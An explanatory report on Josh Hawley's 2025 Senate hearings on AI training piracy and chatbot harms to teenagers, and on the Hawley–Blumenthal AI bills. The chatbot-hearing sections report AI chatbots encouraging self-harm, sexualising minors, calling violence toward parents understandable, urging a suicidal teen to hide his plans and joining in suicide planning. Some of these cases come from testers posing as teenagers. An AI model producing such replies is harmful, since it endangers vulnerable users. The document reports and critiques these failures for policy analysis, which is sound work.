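# Josh Hawley's 2025 AI hearings and the Hawley–Blumenthal AI bills

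## Hawley's subcommittee and the July 2025 hearing on AI training data

In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, held hearings on complaints that artificial intelligence companies had trained their models on pirated books and that their chatbots had harmed teenagers. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, also introduced three bills. One would let people sue over the use of their data, the GUARD Act would keep minors away from AI companions, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act would require federal testing of the most powerful AI systems.

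Hawley held the hearings in the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which he chairs in the 119th Congress (January 2025 to January 2027). *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the July 2025 hearing, lists six Republicans and five Democrats on the subcommittee. The Democrats include Blumenthal and Richard Durbin of Illinois, the ranking member (the minority party's senior member on a panel). Ted Cruz of Texas, who has opposed Hawley on AI more than once, is one of the Republicans.

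### What a subcommittee chair can do

A subcommittee chair can pick a subject, call a hearing and invite witnesses. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* let a single senator take sworn testimony. A chair can also write to a company to ask for documents, but Hawley could not compel testimony or documents alone. Only the chair of the full Judiciary Committee, Charles Grassley of Iowa, can issue a subpoena, and he needs either a committee vote or the agreement of Durbin, who is also the full committee's ranking member.

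The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* explains that the Senate's standing rules give subpoena power to both committees and subcommittees, and that each committee sets its own procedure. Unlike the Judiciary Committee, the Homeland Security Committee lets its subcommittees write their own subpoena rules.

A subcommittee also cannot send a bill to the Senate floor, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* notes. After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the full committee that handles the subject, and that committee's chair decides whether to take it up. If the chair does, members can amend the bill and vote to report it, which puts it on a calendar of bills that the Senate may consider but need not. The Senate can take up a bill quickly by unanimous consent,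 but a single senator can block this by objecting, and the slower route usually requires 60 votes to end debate. The House must then pass the same text, and the president can sign or veto it. All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress, so bills that have not passed when the 119th ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The 2023 proposals

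Hawley and Blumenthal began working together on AI when Democrats controlled the Senate and Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Hawley was its ranking member. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) described an "unusual alignment" between a right-wing populist and a liberal. But both had been state attorneys general and wanted people to be able to sue AI companies.

Their first joint AI bill, in June 2023, concerned Section 230, the federal provision that shields internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. The bill would have made clear that the shield does not cover claims about generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Cruz objected, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023).

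A broader outline followed in September 2023. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, is titled *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) and runs to five short paragraphs. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report serious incidents. The outline also called for private lawsuits over harms, export controls against China and Russia, disclosure about training data and strict limits on generative AI involving children. Blumenthal told a hearing that month that he hoped to achieve legislation by the end of the year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. The three bills of 2025 each take up part of this program.

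### Hawley's reasons, and the fight over state laws

Hawley gave his fullest account of why he wants to regulate AI companies in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference on September 4, 2025. He argued that two decades of consumer technology had moved power from ordinary people to a few companies, and that AI would speed this up by taking away their work. He said self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work almost at once, but offered no evidence for the timing. His economic argument was rooted in a religious objection to transhumanism, the wish to overcome human limits through technology, which he sees as contempt for people who live by physical labor.

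He proposed reserving most jobs for humans, including all driving of cars and trucks. He said Americans should hold property rights in their data and be able to sue companies that use it. He wanted the government to inspect the most advanced AI systems. He also called on Congress to repeal Section 230 outright and seriously consider age verification for chatbots.

Hawley wanted states to be free to regulate AI until Congress acted. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. "I'll try to do everything I can to kill that," Hawley told NOTUS in *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*, arguing that the ban would stop states from protecting people's personal information and artists' work. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, disagreed in the same article, arguing that AI is interstate commerce and that different rules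 in each state would slow American developers and help the country's adversaries.

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, then softened the provision. His version offered $500 million for AI infrastructure through a federal broadband program, on condition that recipients pause their AI rules. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported that Hawley already planned an amendment with Democrats to remove it. In late June he promised to introduce a separate bill if the amendment failed, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The Senate struck the provision by 99 votes to 1. The successful amendment came from Marsha Blackburn, Maria Cantwell, Ed Markey and Susan Collins, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Hawley was an early and loud opponent of the provision, but he did not write the amendment that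 removed it. By November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering reviving the idea in the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress.

### The hearing of July 16, 2025

Two weeks after that vote, the subcommittee held a hearing called "Too Big to Prosecute?" about AI companies' use of copyrighted works to train their models, and in particular where the companies had got the books they used. Language models learn statistical relationships among words from enormous amounts of text, and books are especially useful for this.

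None of the five witnesses came from an AI company. Maxwell Pritt is a lawyer who was suing Meta on behalf of authors. David Baldacci writes bestselling thrillers. Michael Smith, of Carnegie Mellon University, studies the economics of piracy. Bhamati Viswanathan, of New England Law School, and Edward Lee, of Santa Clara University, teach copyright law. Only Lee defended the companies' legal position.

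Hawley opened by accusing AI companies of "the largest intellectual property theft in American history." Most of the evidence concerned Meta and came from documents made public in the authors' lawsuit. Pritt testified that Meta had taken well over 200 terabytes of books and articles from shadow libraries, websites that host unlicensed copies, without paying the copyright holders. Meta used torrenting, in which users upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it, so by Pritt's account it had also sent more than 40 terabytes of pirated works to other people.

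Hawley then displayed messages from Meta employees. One had written, "I don't think we should use pirated material." Another said the trouble was the piracy itself, "and us knowing and being accomplices." A third wanted to move fast and "cut some corners here and there" so that the bad guys would not win. Hawley took the bad guys to be China, but Pritt said they were probably OpenAI and other competitors. In other messages, an engineer explained that the team was avoiding Facebook's servers so that nobody could trace the sharing back to the company. Pritt said Meta had used Amazon's cloud service instead.

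Hawley and Pritt both said in their opening statements that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had approved the use of pirated works. Under questioning, Pritt made the narrower claim that the documents showed staff had "escalated" the decision to Zuckerberg. The passage Hawley read from the judge's opinion was similarly worded, stating that Meta had failed to acquire licenses and, after the escalation, decided to use the torrented works. Pritt added that Meta had assigned two people part-time to seek licenses before concluding that licensing would take too long.

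The messages are good evidence that some employees thought the copying was wrong, but weaker evidence for Hawley's larger claims. He told the hearing that the companies had taken every book and academic article ever written, whereas Pritt spoke of "many millions of works" and called the infringement "likely" the largest by US companies. The case against the other developers was also weaker. Durbin said Anthropic had pirated more than seven million books, and Pritt said lawsuits had revealed that OpenAI had pirated millions of works.

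Baldacci said his son had asked ChatGPT for a plot in the style of a David Baldacci novel, and within seconds it produced three pages with plot lines, twists and character names from his books. He said he had since seen a database indicating that developers had used at least 44 of his novels. Smith cited a review of more than 40 peer-reviewed papers on older forms of piracy, which he and his colleagues had done for the US patent office in 2020. They concluded that piracy reduces creators' income and discourages investment in new work, and that enforcement helps. Those papers studied people who pirated works instead of buying them, and Smith presented the claim that AI training will do similar damage as his own inference.

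Lee based his defense of the companies on fair use, which in American copyright law allows some copying without permission, depending on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California, William Alsup and Vince Chhabria, had ruled on authors' suits against Anthropic and Meta. Both found training highly "transformative" because the companies copied the books to build a new tool with many uses, and the authors had not shown that the models reproduced their works. Lee agreed, but said a model might fail the test if it routinely repeated passages from its training books.

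The judges disagreed about the pirated copies. Alsup treated the downloading as a separate wrong, while Chhabria judged it in light of the training it was done for. Lee sided with Chhabria and noted that the Supreme Court had cited, with apparent approval, a scholar's remark that fair use is not only for "the well-behaved." Pritt answered that Chhabria had specifically declined to decide whether Meta's downloading and sharing, taken together, were fair use. Lee conceded that the sharing "may well be infringement."

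### The bill of July 21, 2025

Five days later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2367, the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025). It would create a federal tort, allowing individuals to sue anyone who used their "covered data" without express, prior consent, or who aided and abetted that use. They could sue in federal or state court.

Covered data includes anything that someone could reasonably link to a specific person, such as browsing history, location, biometric information or an IP address, along with whatever a company infers from it. It also includes any copyrighted work generated by an individual, whether or not it is registered. Training a commercial generative AI system on covered data counts as use, as does producing output that "imitates" or substantially derives from it. The rule on output might cover Baldacci's complaint about novels written in his style,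 even though copyright law generally does not protect style.

Consent must be a clear, affirmative act, given in advance for the specific use, and the defendant has to prove it. Consent obtained by deception or coercion does not count. A company also may not make consent a condition of using its product if it uses more data than the product reasonably needs. If data is to go to third parties, the company must name each of them in a notice separate from its privacy policy, and a link is not enough.

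A plaintiff who wins could recover the largest of three amounts: the actual loss, three times the profits from the use of that person's data, or $1,000. Courts could also award punitive damages and legal fees and order the company to stop. Since it would be hard to say what share of a model's profits comes from one novel, the $1,000 minimum would probably matter most. A winning class of 100,000 writers would be owed at least $100 million. The bill voids contract terms that waive class actions or force arbitration. It leaves stronger state laws in place, consistent with Hawley's position that summer.

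The main objection to the bill is that Congress should wait for the courts. Lee had made this argument at the hearing, before the bill existed, saying that fair use is flexible and depends on the facts of each case, that 44 lawsuits were pending, and that the United States has a national interest in staying ahead of China in AI. S. 2367 would instead create a new tort whose only stated defense is consent, so a company could win on fair use under copyright law and still lose under the tort. Hawley replied to Lee that the gains would go to a few corporations while citizens bore the loss, and that if existing law allows what Meta did, "we need to change the law."

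That is a fair answer on piracy, but the bill covers much more. It would require consent even if a developer had bought every book it used, and it has no exemption for research, journalism or small firms. Viswanathan, who was as critical of the companies as anyone on the panel, thought that enforcing ordinary licensing might be enough for now. Blumenthal defended the wider scope on privacy grounds. He said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, that consumers need their own legal tools and should not have to rely on government enforcement alone.

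As of June 2026, the bill's latest recorded action was its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, according to the legislation tracker Modern Action.

The courts have not settled the question for the whole industry. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' suit before Alsup over its pirated copies. Chhabria's fair use ruling left open the claim that Meta unlawfully distributed books while torrenting them.

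## The Meta investigation and the September 2025 hearing on chatbots

A month after the copyright hearing, Hawley opened an investigation into whether Meta's chatbots harmed children. The investigation followed an August 14, 2025 report by Jeff Horwitz of Reuters on a leaked internal Meta document. The document permitted the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual," produce false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

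The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," ran to more than 200 pages and covered Meta AI and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams had approved it, according to Salon (2025). In one example of an acceptable reply, a chatbot told an eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece." But eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* quoted the document as saying that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable." The rules are therefore good evidence of what Meta would tolerate, but not of how often its chatbots talked to children this way.

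Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It told Reuters that the examples were errors, inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after the reporter asked about them. Meta's explanation is hard to reconcile with three teams having approved the document, though the reviewers may not have considered every example in its 200 pages.

Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School pointed out in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it. The distinction matters because Section 230 may not protect a company from liability for what its own chatbots write.

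### Hawley's demands for documents

The day after the Reuters report, Hawley (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg that the subcommittee would investigate whether Meta's AI products enabled exploitation, deception or other criminal harms to children, and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He wanted to know who had approved the rules and how long they had been in effect. He told Meta to preserve its records, including those on personal devices that staff used for work, and to hand over the following by September 19:

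- every draft and final version of the standards, including regional variants and the policies that came before and after them
- a list of the products they governed, with enforcement guides, known gaps and all controls for minors, including what Meta does when it does not know a user's age
- safety reviews, test reports and incident logs that mentioned minors, sexual role-play, in-person meetings, medical advice, self-harm or criminal exploitation, and anything prepared for senior leaders on these risks
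- drafts and statements about the chatbots' limits on medical advice and protections for minors, whether meant for users, advertisers, app stores, regulators or Congress
- records of who decided to change the standards, when and why, and what then changed in the products

On September 18, two days after the hearing on chatbots, Hawley sent wider demands to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. The demands covered all communications related to the companies' chatbot policies and set a deadline of October 17, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). Hawley offered to discuss confidentiality agreements, so a company could comply without the public seeing what it gave him. He did not threaten a subpoena in either letter, and he could not have issued one alone.

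The hearing itself took place before even Meta's first deadline. It rested on the leaked rules, the families' accounts and outside testing.

### What the parents said

Three parents, a children's advocate and a psychologist testified under oath on September 16. Hawley said he had invited company representatives, including Zuckerberg, but none came. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

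The first witness, a mother from East Texas, testified as Jane Doe. In late 2024 she had sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google over Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. She said her autistic son downloaded it in 2023, when the app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. He had no social media accounts, and his parents had set screen time limits and parental controls. Within months, she said, he had panic attacks, paranoia and homicidal thoughts, and was harming himself. She said the chatbots had encouraged the self-harm, sent him sexual messages, mocked the family's Christian faith and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to their limits on his screen time. He was living in a residential treatment center when she testified.

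Doe said Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration and then refused to take part. She said the company cited a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. Hawley later called the $100 an offer, and Doe agreed, but her opening statement had described it as a cap. She asked Congress for online safety legislation, for safety testing and outside certification before companies release AI products to children, and for a guarantee that families could go to court.

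Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, had sued the same defendants for wrongful death after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. She said chatbots on Character.AI had engaged him in sexual role-play and posed as romantic partners and licensed psychotherapists. When he confided suicidal thoughts, none of them told him to seek help from a human. On his last night, he asked about coming home to the chatbot, and it answered, "Please do, my sweet king." Garcia said the company was withholding some of his final messages as trade secrets. She asked Congress to stop companies from testing products on children, make them release their research, and require age verification that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots.

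Matthew Raine, from Orange County, California, had sued OpenAI three weeks earlier. His son Adam, 16, had used ChatGPT for homework and then as a confidant before he died by suicide in April 2025. Raine said that over about six months ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. When Adam wrote that he wanted his family to discover his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep them hidden. It also offered to write a suicide note. Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. He considered parental controls a bare minimum, because he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old that way either. He also said ChatGPT already refused to discuss some political subjects, so OpenAI could make it refuse conversations like Adam's.

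The chat logs are the strongest part of this evidence. Whatever else was happening in these boys' lives, a message telling a suicidal teenager to hide his plans from his family is a serious failure. The logs are not enough to establish what would have happened without the chatbots, because a teenager who is already in distress may use them more. Doe came closest to addressing this when she said that her son had never harmed himself before and that he started at the same time as a chatbot introduced the idea. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota noted from Raine's written testimony that ChatGPT had referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times but kept encouraging him when he ignored it.

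Three severe cases also cannot show how common such harm is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That estimate covers users of all ages and does not separate those ChatGPT helped from those it harmed or did not affect.

### Tests and surveys

Robbie Torney, of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, presented evidence from tests rather than lawsuits. His group and a Stanford Medicine laboratory had tested chatbots using accounts set up to look like teenagers'. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), he reported that Meta AI responded appropriately in only about one in five conversations in which testers clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm. In one conversation it joined in planning a suicide and later raised the subject again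 unprompted. When a tester posing as a 14-year-old with obvious signs of an eating disorder asked for weight-loss influencers to follow, Meta AI named ten. Another tester posed as a child sexually abused by a teacher, and Meta AI asked questions without suggesting that the child tell anyone.

The Washington Post reviewed the tests and reproduced many of the results. Torney said his researchers were still getting dangerous replies the night before the hearing, after Meta had announced fixes. He also said that when the group shared its findings with Meta before publication, only the company's crisis communications staff replied.

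These tests are better evidence about the product than the parents' accounts, because other people can repeat them. But adults wrote the messages to find failures, so the one-in-five figure may not match what teenagers experience. Meta had made a similar objection that spring, after The Wall Street Journal reported sexual conversations between its chatbots and accounts posing as minors. A spokesman called that use "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical," a statement Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee read out at the hearing. This is a fair point about how often such conversations happen, but it is a poor defense of replies that a child in crisis could get just by describing the crisis.

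Torney told senators that three in four teenagers were using AI companions and that only 37% of parents knew their children used AI. His written testimony shows that these figures came from separate surveys, published in 2025 and 2024 respectively. The first was a nationally representative poll in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and just over half used them regularly. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Edward Markey specifies that the 72% had used one at least once. Torney's definition of a companion also includes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT when people use them for emotional support. Two days after Torney testified, Hawley wrote to the companies that more than 70% of American children "are now using AI chatbots," although the poll covered only teenagers and the figure counted anyone who had ever tried a companion.

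### The psychologist's concerns and the senators' questions

Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association raised five concerns. Companies were putting chatbots into toys for infants and toddlers, who need human adults to learn language and relationships. Adolescents are unusually sensitive to social feedback, and chatbots that agree with everything deprive them of practice with ordinary conflict. Companies had few limits on how they could use the private information children typed into chatbots. People were using AI to make fake sexual images of other people, mostly women and children. Chatbots were also claiming to be licensed psychologists, which Prinstein wanted Congress to prohibit.

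He was more cautious about long-term effects, telling Senator Katie Britt of Alabama that "we need desperately more research." The studies available by then did not settle the question. In a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with nearly 1,000 adults in 2025, the people who used ChatGPT most reported more loneliness and dependence on it. But participants largely chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may have used it more. The trial also included no teenagers.

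Durbin asked the parents what warning signs they had seen. Each described a son who had withdrawn from the family, though Raine had recognized this only in hindsight. Klobuchar asked whether anyone on the panel thought Congress should prevent states from regulating AI, and nobody did. Blackburn said the subcommittee might subpoena Meta's executives if they would not answer questions voluntarily.

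Hawley wanted to establish that the companies had done this deliberately. Torney agreed that they designed chatbots to hold teenagers' attention. Hawley read Meta's leaked rules to Garcia and Doe, whose sons had used Character.AI, and said that the companies were different but had "the same policy." The parents described similar behavior by the chatbots, but nobody produced evidence that Character.AI had written similar rules. Hawley then asked which companies were worst. Torney named Meta and Character.AI, and said that policies like Meta's explained his group's test results.

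Blumenthal focused more on the law. He said companies were arguing in court that a chatbot is a service, which would exempt it from product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. He compared AI to a car with bad brakes and said nobody would blame the driver for the crash. When he asked whether safeguards were hard to build, Prinstein answered that other countries already required safer defaults for young users. Blumenthal also promoted the Kids Online Safety Act, his bill with Blackburn to give online platforms a duty of care toward minors. The Senate had passed it 91 to 3 in the previous Congress, but the House had not.

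### What the companies changed, and where the lawsuits went

In late August, after Hawley's first letter, Meta had said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and would restrict which AI characters teenagers could use. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to all AI characters while it built a version with parental controls, but still let them use the Meta AI assistant, which had failed many of Torney's tests.

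On the morning of the hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a plan to estimate users' ages and treat teenagers differently from adults. Hawley held up a copy and said the companies could not be trusted. OpenAI introduced parental controls later that month. In February 2026, ten months after Adam's death, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Character.AI went furthest, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18, which it did the next month. This was close to what Garcia had asked Congress to require, although the change's effect depends on how well the company can identify minors. The hearing, the lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots that began in September put pressure on the companies at the same time, so it is hard to credit Hawley's investigation alone with any of these changes.

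The lawsuits have not produced a verdict on whether a chatbot caused a death. Garcia said at the hearing that the judge in her case had so far rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her suit and others from families in Texas, Colorado and New York on undisclosed terms. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death in a November 2025 court filing, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

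The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *FAIR Act would help to restore justice* describes a case that appears to be Doe's. Character Technologies pointed out that the family's children had clicked "Accept" on its terms and conditions, and the court sent the case to arbitration.

### Giving families a day in court

Durbin previewed a liability bill at the hearing, and he and Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025 as S. 2937, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025). It would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims in federal court, which would remove the defense Blumenthal had described. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley said parents can sue the manufacturer if a faulty toy car hurts their child, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently.

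According to the National Law Review, a developer could be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn, or a broken express warranty, and in some cases could be liable without proof of carelessness, under strict liability. A business that deploys someone else's system could be liable if it modified or misused the system without authorization, but it could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and able to pay. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue, generally within four years.

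The bill covers much more than chatbots for children. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that makes recommendations or helps with decisions. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, if the plaintiff sued afterward. This could help families like the three at the hearing, but the National Law Review warned that imposing new liability for companies' past conduct raises due process concerns. Families would still have to prove that the AI system caused the harm, which is the hardest part of these cases.

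As of June 2026, AIP's science policy tracker page *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* listed no action on the bill after its introduction. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a month after the AI LEAD Act, left enforcement to the Justice Department and the states. When a reporter asked about letting families sue as well, Hawley said there was "more to do," according to Roll Call's *Senators unveil bipartisan chatbot child safety bill* (2025).

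A right to sue would do little for a family in Doe's position if the company could still send the claim to arbitration. Hawley and Durbin took up this problem in an investigation of the online gaming platform Roblox, which *Hawley, Durbin Launch Investigation into Child Sexual Abuse on Roblox* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026) announced on August 13, 2026. Roblox faced nearly 200 suits in federal court over grooming, extortion and sexual exploitation, according to the Taiwanese news report *美跨黨派立法防堵兒少性剝削 禁遊戲巨頭藉定型化契約避訟* (何, 2026).

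On November 16 the two senators introduced the No Forced Arbitration for Child Sexual Exploitation and Cyber Injuries Act. In cases where a minor was harmed online, it would stop companies from enforcing arbitration agreements signed before the dispute arose (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Britt, Blumenthal and Cory Booker of New Jersey have a separate bill, which 何 describes as also covering physical injury, psychological trauma and invasions of privacy.

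The subcommittee held a hearing on Roblox the next day. The witnesses were two survivors, a lawyer from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and Northwestern University law professor Myriam Gilles, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Roblox and Online Gaming* (2026). Roblox's chief executive declined to attend. Gilles told senators that Congress had ended forced arbitration for sexual assault victims in 2022, but that Roblox argued the law covered only completed physical assaults and did not apply to platforms. A California judge had rejected Roblox's attempt to enforce its arbitration clause in a case involving the alleged kidnapping and assault of a ten-year-old, according to The Capitol Forum's *Judge Denies Roblox’s Motion to Compel Arbitration in 10-Year-Old’s Alleged Kidnapping Case* (2026). A child harmed entirely online, as Doe says her son was, would have a weaker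 claim under the 2022 law.

Roblox replied that it checks ages before users can chat and gives those under 16 more protective settings. A spokesperson told Mollenkamp that "a legal position about arbitration is not a measure of a company's safety record." That is true, but private arbitration makes a safety record harder for outsiders to examine.

The new bill would remove only part of the obstacle Doe described. According to Mollenkamp, it deals with arbitration. The $100 cap on liability is a separate contract term, so a family that reached court might still have to persuade a judge to strike it.

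## The GUARD Act: keeping minors away from AI companions

On October 28, 2025, six weeks after the parents testified, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 3062, the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act, to keep everyone under 18 off AI companions. Britt, Mark Warner of Virginia and Chris Murphy of Connecticut were the other original sponsors. The Judiciary Committee replaced the whole text the following spring. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints both versions, with the original struck through.

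### Which products count as AI companions

Both versions define an AI chatbot broadly, as software that takes open-ended input and gives answers that are not fully predetermined. They exclude a tool only if its replies are limited and it cannot discuss anything outside a narrow purpose. The introduced version applied to anyone who owned, operated or offered a chatbot to people in the United States. The committee limited this to those who make one publicly available to consumers, which should exempt a chatbot a company runs only for its own staff.

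The committee changed the definition of an AI companion much more. In the introduced version, a companion was a chatbot with human-like responses that was designed to "encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The committee version depends on how the chatbot behaves. It has to simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user in one of two ways. The first is by persistently suggesting affection or attachment, or engaging with the user's emotional disclosures. The second is by keeping up a persona and presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

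The two definitions give different results for some products:

| Product | Introduced version | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play app whose characters act as friends or partners | Companion, because its makers designed it to simulate companionship | Companion, because it presents lasting fictional characters who simulate a relationship |
| General assistant that a teenager confides in | Depends on whether its design encourages or facilitates emotional interaction | Depends on how it answers the teenager, whatever its makers intended |
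| Shop's help bot that can discuss only orders and returns | Not a chatbot | Not a chatbot |

The general assistant is hard to classify, and Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT was a similar case. Under the introduced version, a developer could argue that it had designed the product for homework and office work. That argument would help less under the committee version, which does not mention design. A sympathetic conversation about a breakup might be enough to make the assistant a companion if a court read "sustained" as applying only to relationships and not to emotional interaction. So although the committee narrowed the bill overall, it may have made a general assistant easier to classify as a companion. The developer would then have to check every user's age and shut minors out, or train the assistant to avoid such conversations.

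A shop's bot loses its exemption if it runs on a general model and will also help with homework. The introduced version would then have required the shop to check the age of every customer who used the bot, while the committee version would mainly require it to add disclosures.

### Accounts, age checks and the ban

The biggest reduction in the bill's scope is that the committee version requires accounts and age checks only for AI companions, while the introduced version required them for all chatbots.

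The procedure is much the same in both. The act would take effect 180 days after becoming law, when companies would have to freeze existing accounts until the users proved they were adults. New users would have to prove it when they signed up, and companies would have to repeat the checks periodically. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that people would need to produce identification, biometrics or financial data every time they talked to a companion. That overstates the requirement, although the bill does not specify how often companies would have to repeat the checks.

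Users could not prove their age by typing in a birth date or ticking a box. The introduced version named government identification and allowed other commercially reasonable methods that worked "reliably and accurately." The committee's version requires "reasonable certainty" instead, and lets companies rely on age information from a bank, an app store or a phone's operating system if it comes from verified identification. It still allows other methods, so a company might be able to estimate age from a face scan.

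Companies would have to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it when sending it, delete it when they no longer reasonably needed it, and never sell or share it. The committee extended these duties to outside firms that run the checks and barred companies from using firms tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

The ban is one sentence long. If the age check shows that a user is a minor, the company must block that user from every AI companion it offers. The ban has no exception for parental permission or for older teenagers. Because it depends on the result of the check, a company would probably not violate it if a teenager got past a reasonable check. Adults who cannot or will not prove their age would also lose access.

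### Disclosures and crimes

The disclosure rules still apply to every chatbot and users of all ages. A chatbot would have to state at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system, and could not claim to be human if asked. The bill as introduced also required a reminder every 30 minutes, but the committee dropped that requirement. Chatbots could not claim to be licensed therapists, doctors or other professionals, as Garcia said a Character.AI chatbot had done. They would have to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at "reasonably regular intervals" afterward, that they do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

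The bill also creates two crimes, which cover all chatbots and carry fines but no prison time. The first, as introduced, prohibited designing, developing or offering a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it posed a risk of soliciting minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct or produce images of it. The committee removed the references to risk, designing and developing. A company would now commit the crime if it offered a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding that the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, describes or simulates such conduct to them erotically, or gives them erotic material depicting it.

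This offense might not cover much of what Meta's leaked rules allowed. It uses an existing federal definition of sexually explicit conduct, which covers actual or simulated sexual acts and lewd display. The rules' sample reply to an eight-year-old probably would not meet that definition. The ban on companions would do more to prevent that conversation, if the chatbot counted as a companion.

The second offense concerns suicide, self-harm and violence. The introduced version covered a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" such acts, whatever the user's age. The committee version adds homicide and requires that the chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces" the act. It covers only minors, so it would not protect the young adults Raine was also worried about. Urging a teenager to hide suicidal plans from his family arguably "encourages" suicide, but a prosecutor would find it harder to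 show that it "solicits" or "induces" suicide.

### Enforcement and state laws

The committee raised the maximum criminal fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offense, and made the same change to the civil penalty for breaking the rules on age checks, disclosures and minors' access. Some coverage of the vote, including The Record's, gave the old figure.

The US attorney general could sue for civil penalties, restitution and an order to comply. The introduced version also let the attorney general issue subpoenas during an investigation. The committee removed that power and barred the Justice Department from writing regulations that add requirements the act does not expressly authorize.

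The bill does not define what counts as one violation, so a company could not know its maximum civil penalty in advance. The bill states only that each violation "shall be considered a separate violation," which is circular. If a company failed to verify 1,000 companion accounts and a court counted each account as one violation, the maximum penalty would be 1,000 × $250,000, or $250 million, compared with $100 million under the introduced version. A court might instead count days or conversations, or treat the lack of an age check as a single violation with a maximum penalty of $250,000.

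State attorneys general could also sue, but only for an order to stop the violation, not for the $250,000 fines. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, mistakenly wrote that state officials would enforce the fines along with federal officials. The committee also limited state suits to the rules on age checks, disclosures and minors' access, so states could not sue over the two crimes.

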